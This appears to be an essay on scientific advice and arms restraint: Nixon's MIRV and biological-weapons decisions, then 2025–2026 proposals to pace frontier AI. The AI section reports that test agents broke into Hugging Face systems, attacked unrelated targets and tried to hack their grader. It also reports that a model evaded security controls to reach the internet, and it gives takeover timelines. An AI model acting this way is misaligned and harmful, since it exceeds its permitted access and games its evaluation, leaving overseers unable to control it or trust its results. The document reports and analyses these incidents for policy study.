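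MIRVs were useful as a bargaining counter only if Nixon was willing to trade them, and he was not. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki the following month, and he did not let Smith's delegation raise the subject.

Both governments finally made proposals on MIRVs in April 1970:

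| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal suited the country that made it. The American proposal would have let the United States go on manufacturing a weapon it had almost finished testing, while preventing the Soviet Union from testing one at all. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and left the Americans no way to check its ban on production and deployment.

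Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and added the demand for inspectors because it knew the Soviets would refuse. Nixon's private remarks support this argument. But the Soviet offer was no easier to accept, and Kissinger told McCloy in December that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" when Americans asked about it. McCloy's committee had a good answer to this, which was that the United States had never offered a ban on testing, production and deployment that did not require inspectors, so the Soviets had never refused one. Nobody can know how they would have responded, and the same is true of the hydrogen bomb test ban proposed in 1952.

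### How the window for a ban closed

Satellites and radar could observe a missile releasing several warheads in a test, but they could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo. A ban was therefore fairly easy to verify as long as neither country had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. Once one country had reached that stage, which the House subcommittee called the "point of no return", the other would have to assume that any of its rival's missiles might carry them.

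Even a ban agreed in time would have needed detailed rules. A country might test a MIRV system while releasing only one warhead, launch from deep inside its territory, or hide the warheads in a cloud of metal strips that confused radar. The subcommittee wanted the two sides to agree on how to conduct all future missile tests. Most of its witnesses thought a ban should cover MRVs as well, because nobody could be sure which kind the Soviet Union was testing. Wheeler objected that the broader ban would also stop tests of the Polaris missile, on which most of the American submarine force relied.

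The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. President Johnson had hoped to begin arms talks that autumn, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia days later and the talks did not start. Nixon did not open them until November 1969. When Smith proposed his halt in June 1969, the Air Force had carried out 7 Minuteman MIRV tests and planned 21 more over the next year. By the time both sides had presented proposals, in April 1970, about two months of the test programme remained.

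The Air Force put its first MIRVed Minuteman missiles into service in June 1970. (Kieninger gives 1971–72, which fits Poseidon better.) After American testing ended that summer, the Soviet Union would not accept a ban on tests alone, because it would have stopped only Soviet tests. McCloy's committee recommended its December standstill partly because it would freeze Soviet MIRVs "at a primitive level compared to our own". Nixon found this attractive, but it gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse.

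The committee and Kissinger both thought the Soviet programme was further along than it was. The committee saw signs of MIRV development in recent Soviet tests, and Kissinger suggested that deployment might already have started. The Soviet Union did not begin MIRV flight tests until 1973. American intelligence could have verified a Soviet halt for almost three years after the summer of 1970, but it had become hard to give the Soviet Union the same assurance about the United States.

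### The Soviet response and Kissinger's regret

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, four years after the United States. By then Kissinger had started to worry about them. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that having equally good MIRVs on both sides "just makes it a first strike world again". That May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

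By this time MIRVs had lost nearly all their value as a bargaining counter, because the United States could no longer offer to refrain from developing them. Kissinger considered giving up a new bomber or submarine instead. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each country could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, enough for most of what both were planning.

On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. This was an unusual admission from a serving official, but he did not say that he should have sought a ban or that the Soviet Union would have accepted one. He had received advice on the subject in June 1969, when his staff sent him the arms control agency's calculation that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978, more than three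 for every Minuteman silo.

That forecast was close, though a few years early. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles with about ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all. Its whole land-based force had about 6,400 warheads on some 1,400 missiles, up from roughly one warhead per missile before 1974. The total had grown fourfold but was less than half the 14,000 in some American intelligence projections. The United States had meanwhile gone from 1,054 land-based warheads to 2,154 without adding missiles, and its Poseidon submarines carried nearly 5,000 more.

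The growth in numbers may not have given the Soviet Union a usable first strike. The physicist Pavel Podvig later found in Soviet records that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than American analysts had believed. But American officials could not know that, and they spent years and a lot of money looking for a less vulnerable way to base their own missiles, as McCloy's committee had predicted.

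### Later limits, and their end in 2026

The two countries eventually found ways around the verification problem. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never came into force, counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. This made it possible to verify a ceiling on such missiles, but not a ban. By the early 1990s Moscow had also agreed to let inspectors look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads.

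In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have eliminated all land-based missiles with MIRVs. It never came into force, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States still reduced its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each by 2014, but kept the ability to put more back. Russia continued to build land-based missiles with several warheads.

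New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed MIRVs within that total. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments had not signed such an agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor was ready.

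## Biological weapons, 1969: a case in which the advisers prevailed

In the autumn of 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether while refusing to trade away MIRVs. Biological weapons are designed to spread disease among people, animals or crops. PSAC's opposition to Safeguard had not persuaded him, but PSAC had also recommended giving up biological weapons, and by November nearly every agency he consulted agreed.

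### The American programme and Laird's request

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. The Army did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, ran tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and in the Pacific, and kept a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas that could begin production in 30 days.

The biological weapons programme was small. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of a National Security Council meeting at which General Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs said the stockpile came to pounds, not tons. Research, development and testing took 80 per cent of the programme, and agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. If that $7 million was the remaining 20 per cent, the whole programme cost about $35 million a year. By comparison, the lowest cost estimate for MIRVs was $10 billion.

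American policy was unsettled. According to a staff summary for the National Security Council, the country had renounced the first use of lethal biological weapons but kept the option of striking first with incapacitating ones, which are meant to make people ill without killing many of them.

In January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration, a Pentagon draft called the stockpile "appropriate in size and mix", pending further study (Department of Defense, *Theater Nuclear Forces*, 1969). Three months later Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that he expected criticism to grow. On 28 May Nixon ordered a single study of both chemical and biological weapons.

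The public was mostly worried about chemical weapons. American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, thousands of sheep had died near Dugway in 1968 after a nerve gas test, and the Army was dumping old chemical munitions at sea.

### What the scientists advised

A PSAC study completed that summer recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stocks and build no new ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent these recommendations to Kissinger on 22 October with his endorsement.

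Kissinger also had a paper from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague. *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969) formally asked for less than PSAC did. The United States had signed the Protocol in 1925 but had not ratified it. The Protocol bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons but lets countries make them, store them and use them in retaliation. Meselson's reasons, however, also supported giving up the weapons.

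He argued that lethal germ weapons could deter an attack only by threatening to destroy populations, which American nuclear forces already did. They were also poorly suited to retaliation, because disease takes time to develop. DuBridge later told Nixon that the victims of an attack might take about two weeks to fall ill, and that retaliating might take another two. The enemy's population would then take time to fall ill as well.

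Meselson thought incapacitating weapons were too uncertain to rely on. They might kill far more people than intended, including civilians, or make too few soldiers ill to matter. He could imagine using them only to slow an enemy that had trapped a large American force.

Meselson's most original argument was that the main American interest lay in keeping other nations from acquiring germ weapons. A germ weapon that could threaten a large city was much simpler and cheaper to acquire than a nuclear one, so it gave countries without nuclear weapons another way to threaten great powers. The American programme might already have made other countries doubt that germ weapons would stay unused.

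The scientists could consistently call germ weapons unreliable and fear their spread, because an attacker who wants to terrorise a city needs much less precision than a general who wants to stop an army. The claim of unreliability was still the weakest part of their case. Government officials noted that tests suggested the weapons could be controlled in battle, and *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having "finally reached fruition" just before Nixon ended it. The argument that nuclear weapons made germ weapons redundant would have held even if germ weapons worked, whereas the GAC's 1949 advice lost force once the hydrogen bomb became feasible.

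Kissinger's staff had also heard from scientists outside the government. On 25 July Meselson and the biochemist Paul Doty chaired a meeting of 29 experts in Massachusetts. Joseph Slater, president of the Salk Institute, reported the results to Kissinger. According to Slater (1969), the group thought biological weapons added nothing to nuclear deterrence and was interested in a former ambassador's proposal for a unilateral ban that would leave the United States free to answer a biological attack by other means. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff was one of the 29, and he then helped prepare Kissinger for the autumn's meetings.

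### The Joint Chiefs resist, then give way

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the factory. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records that their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, told officials on 30 October that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians. He also argued that if a strict nuclear arms agreement came into force, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it, and that incapacitating weapons might help to capture an island.

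The other agencies didn't find this convincing. Vincent McRae of the White House science office said there was little evidence of how well the weapons would work even on an island. When an official imagined using biological weapons almost as a strategic weapon, together with nuclear weapons, Kissinger asked why anyone would then need the biological ones.

Nixon met the National Security Council on 18 November for an hour and three-quarters, compared with the seven minutes Truman had spent on the hydrogen bomb recommendation. Wheeler argued that the programme was cheap, that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe, and that no one could easily verify what an enemy had. But he also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and he worried that a nuclear reply might escalate. That risk is a weakness of relying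 on nuclear deterrence, but a biological reply that took weeks to work would hardly have been an adequate substitute. Wheeler soon conceded that the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones. He said they would like a minimal defensive research programme, which was close to what the other agencies wanted.

Laird told Nixon that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce them. He mainly wanted to save chemical weapons, which he thought were necessary for deterrence and which the United States was "on the verge of losing." He said that opponents of biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, so the government should separate the two.

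### The renunciation, toxins and the convention

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating, and told Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Research would continue for defensive purposes, including any work on offensive methods needed to design defences.

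The decision on chemical weapons was much more limited. The United States had already promised not to use lethal chemicals first, and Nixon extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals. He also agreed to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. But he kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and excluded tear gas and herbicides from the promise. Wampler's introduction wrongly describes the decision as also ending the offensive chemical programme.

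The November order did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that do not multiply or spread from person to person. Officials disagreed about whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger another paper, urging the government to treat them as biological. In February DuBridge favoured a milder option that would have let the Pentagon develop toxins once chemists could make them without living organisms (DuBridge's memorandum to Kissinger). Nixon went further than his science adviser and renounced toxins however they were made. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says he did so because of Meselson. Meselson had argued for the policy Nixon chose, but Kissinger's staff had been working on the question for a month before Meselson's paper arrived.

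Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons or toxins for hostile purposes, and must destroy any they have. By then the United States had destroyed its declared military stocks.

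### Why Nixon took this advice

The advisers probably prevailed mainly because the United States had a substitute for biological weapons. In the case of the Super, the GAC had also said that existing atomic bombs would be enough, but the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense disagreed. In 1969 the Secretary of Defense said that biological weapons deterred nothing, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expected to answer a biological attack with other weapons.

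The programme also had few defenders. No armed service depended on it for its main mission, and it spent too little to support a large industry. Kissinger said in October that the military's lack of interest in biological weapons was a form of "tacit arms control". Even the chiefs cared more about keeping chemical weapons, which the decision allowed.

Public pressure helped start the review, but it doesn't explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones, since chemical weapons had caused most of the scandals. Laird's plan explains this better. Officials hoped to protect chemical weapons by giving up biological ones, which they valued less. Mauroni thinks this partly failed, because Congress and others continued to treat the two together and made it hard to modernise chemical weapons.

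Nixon also gained politically. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have done the same. Jerome Wiesner, who had opposed Nixon on missile defence, called to say the announcement was "absolutely great". But neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that neither thought he had given up much.

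The advisers' discretion may have helped too. On the evening of the announcement, Meselson telephoned Kissinger and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to a note of the call, filed with Slater's letter, Kissinger said it had, because it showed insiders and outsiders working together. He added that doing it quietly had made it hard to mobilise opposition. Garwin's public testimony had helped to stop the supersonic airliner, but on biological weapons the scientists already had the Secretary of Defense on their side and did not need Congress to overrule anyone.

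Finally, Nixon did not wait for Soviet agreement. If he had made the decision conditional on it, negotiators would first have had to agree on inspections, and the chiefs could have cited any doubt about Soviet compliance as a reason to keep the stocks. He could renounce the weapons unilaterally because his advisers thought that giving them up would leave the country no worse off, even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

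### The Soviet Union cheats

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme it had begun decades earlier. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons work among vaccine and drug research. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American diplomats raised the matter the following year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible during the 1980s. In 1992, after President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, Meselson led an investigation that traced the deaths to the laboratory.

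Did American restraint encourage the Soviet programme? Wampler suggests that the Soviets suspected the United States had never given up its biological weapons. The suspicion had some basis. American defensive research included some study of offensive methods, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. But the Soviet expansion had already begun by then, so the revelation could at most have given Soviet officials another reason to continue.

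Nixon's example failed to change the main rival's behaviour. A later Soviet government exploited American restraint over biological weapons, much as Sakharov claimed Stalin's government would have done over the hydrogen bomb. The episode is the nearest thing to a real test of his claim.

It is hard to show that the United States lost anything by giving up biological weapons. The Soviet Union kept its own weapons secret, so they could not deter anyone, and Soviet leaders could not threaten to use them without admitting that they had broken the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. They could have used the weapons in a war, perhaps with terrible results, but an American stockpile would not have protected anyone from infection. Vaccines, detectors and masks might have, and Nixon's order allowed work on all of them. The main danger was that Americans would trust the treaty and neglect those defences.

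A larger American programme might have deterred a Soviet biological attack slightly better than nuclear weapons alone, but nobody at the 1969 meetings explained how. It would also have given other governments a reason to build their own. Meselson mainly hoped that countries without nuclear weapons would forgo biological ones. Iraq produced them in the 1980s, but most countries with the necessary scientific skill apparently did not. Nobody can say how much Nixon's decision or the convention contributed to that restraint, since many of these countries may have doubted that the weapons were useful.

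### A treaty without inspectors

The convention has no verification system. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia now has one. Monitors could detect tests of hydrogen bombs and MIRVs from a distance, but a germ weapons factory can look like a vaccine plant, and a dangerous stockpile takes up little space.

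American officials saw this problem in 1969 but had little reason to insist on solving it. At the October meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. This was sound reasoning about what the United States would give up by signing, but once Nixon had renounced the weapons, he had no biological programme left to trade for Soviet inspections.

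In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another's experts visit suspected sites. The visits ended after a few years, and Western inspectors had not gained access to Russia's military laboratories. A wider group of countries spent the late 1990s negotiating inspection rules for the convention, but in July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the proposed rules. It doubted they would catch violators and feared they would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

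In December 2022, the convention's members agreed to set up a working group to reconsider verification and aim to finish by the end of 2025. By August 2025 it had not agreed on any measures. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work.

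## Calls to slow frontier AI, 2025–2026, and how governments answered

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies, most of them American, build these systems and largely decide for themselves what to train next. In 2025 and 2026, scientists, company employees and eventually some chief executives asked governments to help slow this work. Some wanted a ban on the most powerful systems, but most wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

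### Official advice: a race and a warning

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, urged Congress to set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Congressional leaders appoint the twelve commissioners, who come mostly from politics, national security and business. Their job is to watch how economic ties with China affect American security, so they had much more reason to ask who would have the technology first than whether anyone could control it.

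The United Nations has a more scientific body, but its mandate is narrower. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot advise governments to forgo the capability that causes it. The reports must also exclude military matters, where the argument that a rival will build the capability first is strongest.

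The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

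A second publication, on 21 September, dealt with an incident from that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal nobody intended, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat its uncertainty as evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

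Neither the commission nor the UN panel advised Washington to slow down, so President Trump received no recommendation from them like the one the GAC gave Truman. The calls for restraint that he rejected came from people with no official standing as advisers.

### Statements by scientists and company employees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Governments would keep the prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, both signed.

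The signatories called on everyone, not just the United States, to stop building. Their conditions concerned scientific knowledge rather than rivals' actions. But they did not explain how to make a reluctant government comply, or how other countries would find out if it cheated.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less in *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,171 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

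The signatories did not ask anyone to use the tools yet, which helps explain why they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The Franck committee of 1945 had also organised itself, but its members did not run the project they were worried about.

The signatories disagreed about how much was at stake. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Both positions fit the statement, because it commits its supporters to having a way to slow development but doesn't specify when to use it.

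### Amodei's essay and the reply from Washington

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

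He said he had not supported a slowdown earlier, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, and he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could study that behaviour. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

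This is a useful test for any proposed delay, although it is a little unfair to the campaigners of 2023. A delay can also be used to write laws and build the means to verify an agreement, neither of which requires a dangerous model. In their July statement, the employees largely complained that nobody had done this work.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
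- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify one.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. The other two steps depended on other people. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

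Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the same day that they shared Amodei's concerns. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027 because of safety concerns. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who quickly agreed, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia as a dissenter.

*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that Trump, speaking at his golf resort in Ireland on the Sunday, called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins." He accepted that the country could have guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, saying that China would overtake the United States and that hasty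 regulation would lose the race. He preferred that companies take the lead in making AI safer.

Johnson objected to a moratorium, whereas Amodei had proposed pacing, which slows work without stopping it. But Johnson's worry applies to a slowdown too. Parekh reports that Amodei later estimated American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the United States alone gave up a year or two, it would lose that lead and probably fall behind. The delay Amodei hoped for therefore requires China to slow down as well, either voluntarily or because it cannot get enough advanced chips. His answer relies on both negotiation and export controls. The controls make negotiation somewhat harder, because a government that cannot buy the best chips has reason to suspect that a proposal to slow down is another way of keeping it behind.

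### "Go ahead"

The most direct reply to the companies came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-chair of PCAST, today's counterpart of the committee that advised Eisenhower and Nixon. He was posting on social media, not presenting advice from PCAST. Duster quotes his answer to Altman and Amodei as "go ahead." Sacks wrote that he had not seen what they saw in their laboratories, and that he supported them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down. But he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

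Sacks was right that this dispute is unusual because Amodei and Altman control what their companies train. If they think a model is too dangerous to build, they can decide not to build it, and nobody will overrule them. Oppenheimer could not stop the Super and Garwin could not cancel the supersonic airliner, because the government controlled both projects.

His argument fails for a joint slowdown, which is mostly what they were asking for. If one company stops, it will delay its own models, but the others will reach the same point a few months later. The companies also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, since that is how a cartel raises prices. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, so the companies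 do need permission for those.

Sacks also questioned the companies' motives, pointing out that they could face enormous product-liability claims if someone used their models in a damaging cyberattack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that nothing about AI's future was inevitable and that commercial competition was producing bad results. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares, and he did not think that Amodei or the industry should be in charge of policing it.

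These accusations call for different remedies. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to be careful, which is the purpose of liability law. A market leader that wants everyone to slow down is more worrying, because a shared limit on development speed could preserve its lead. Amodei's essay gives some support to this suspicion, since he presented it as a benefit that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. The remedy is to have someone other than the leading companies set and check the limits. The suspicion is not a reason to doubt that the danger exists, which has to be judged on evidence such as the Hugging Face incident.

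### A bill to ban superintelligence and a voluntary accord

OpenAI soon acted without permission, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause was a response to that specific failure, whereas Amodei had proposed a general slowdown. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

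On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most restrictive proposal from any American legislators that month. According to the sponsors' summary, the act would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

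The bill's main difficulty is its definition. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might include models already on sale. Another part of the definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what the sponsors fear but harder to test for.

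The bill also provides for an advisory board of AI experts to give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The board's role would resemble the GAC's role in advising the AEC, except that Congress would already have decided to forgo superintelligence, and the board would advise the officials who enforced that decision.

Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a researcher in OpenAI's safety department who thought that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." But the bill has not become law. Cappelletti had considered it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

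Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

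The accord gave Amodei something close to his first step. Outside evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to verify. But in Basu's summary, the accord told its signatories to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". They agreed to inspection but not to any limit on their speed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

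### The evidence for acceleration

Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development soon received outside support. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the effect with unusual access to Anthropic and published its report in early November. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that it already had.

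Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She writes in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition matters because a doubling of speed could be a single step or the start of a process in which each gain produces a larger one, and it is hard to tell which from a measurement at one time.

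Some researchers called for a pause without waiting for better evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

### The proposals of 30 November

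Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. So he and Trump both accept the argument that a rival must not build AI first, but they disagree about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety.

Amodei's essay outlines a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and submit to outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or use of models whose capabilities had grown without matching improvements in safety. The law would also impose a waiting period before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which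 a qualified agency could lengthen.

The waiting period is aimed at the stage when a finished AI model can start work on its successor before the public has heard of it. The weapons cases had no such stage, because a hydrogen bomb in storage does not help anyone design a better one. A rule that governed only commercial releases would miss this stage.

Anthropic adopted several measures immediately, which Amodei described as experiments:

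- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it at once.
- Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better ways to detect misuse.
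- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

The training delay and the release pause affect different things, though headlines tended to conflate them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the release pause, which protects the public from misuse but does not stop the company from using new models itself. Delaying pretraining slows development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

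OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence could become. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

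That is a strong statement of principle, but the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity at least gives negotiators a number to argue about, but it may not track danger, since two models that predict text equally well could differ in how well they attack computers or how reliably they follow instructions.

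### How much time a waiting period would buy

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because the company can keep working with its previous model. For example, if a new model would make research 25 per cent faster, a hypothetical 60-day wait would set the company back 12 days, because the old model can do in 60 days what the new one would do in 48. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days. These losses add up over successive generations of models.

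Two groups have estimated the total. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives median estimates from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) also uses the group's latest model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

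| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

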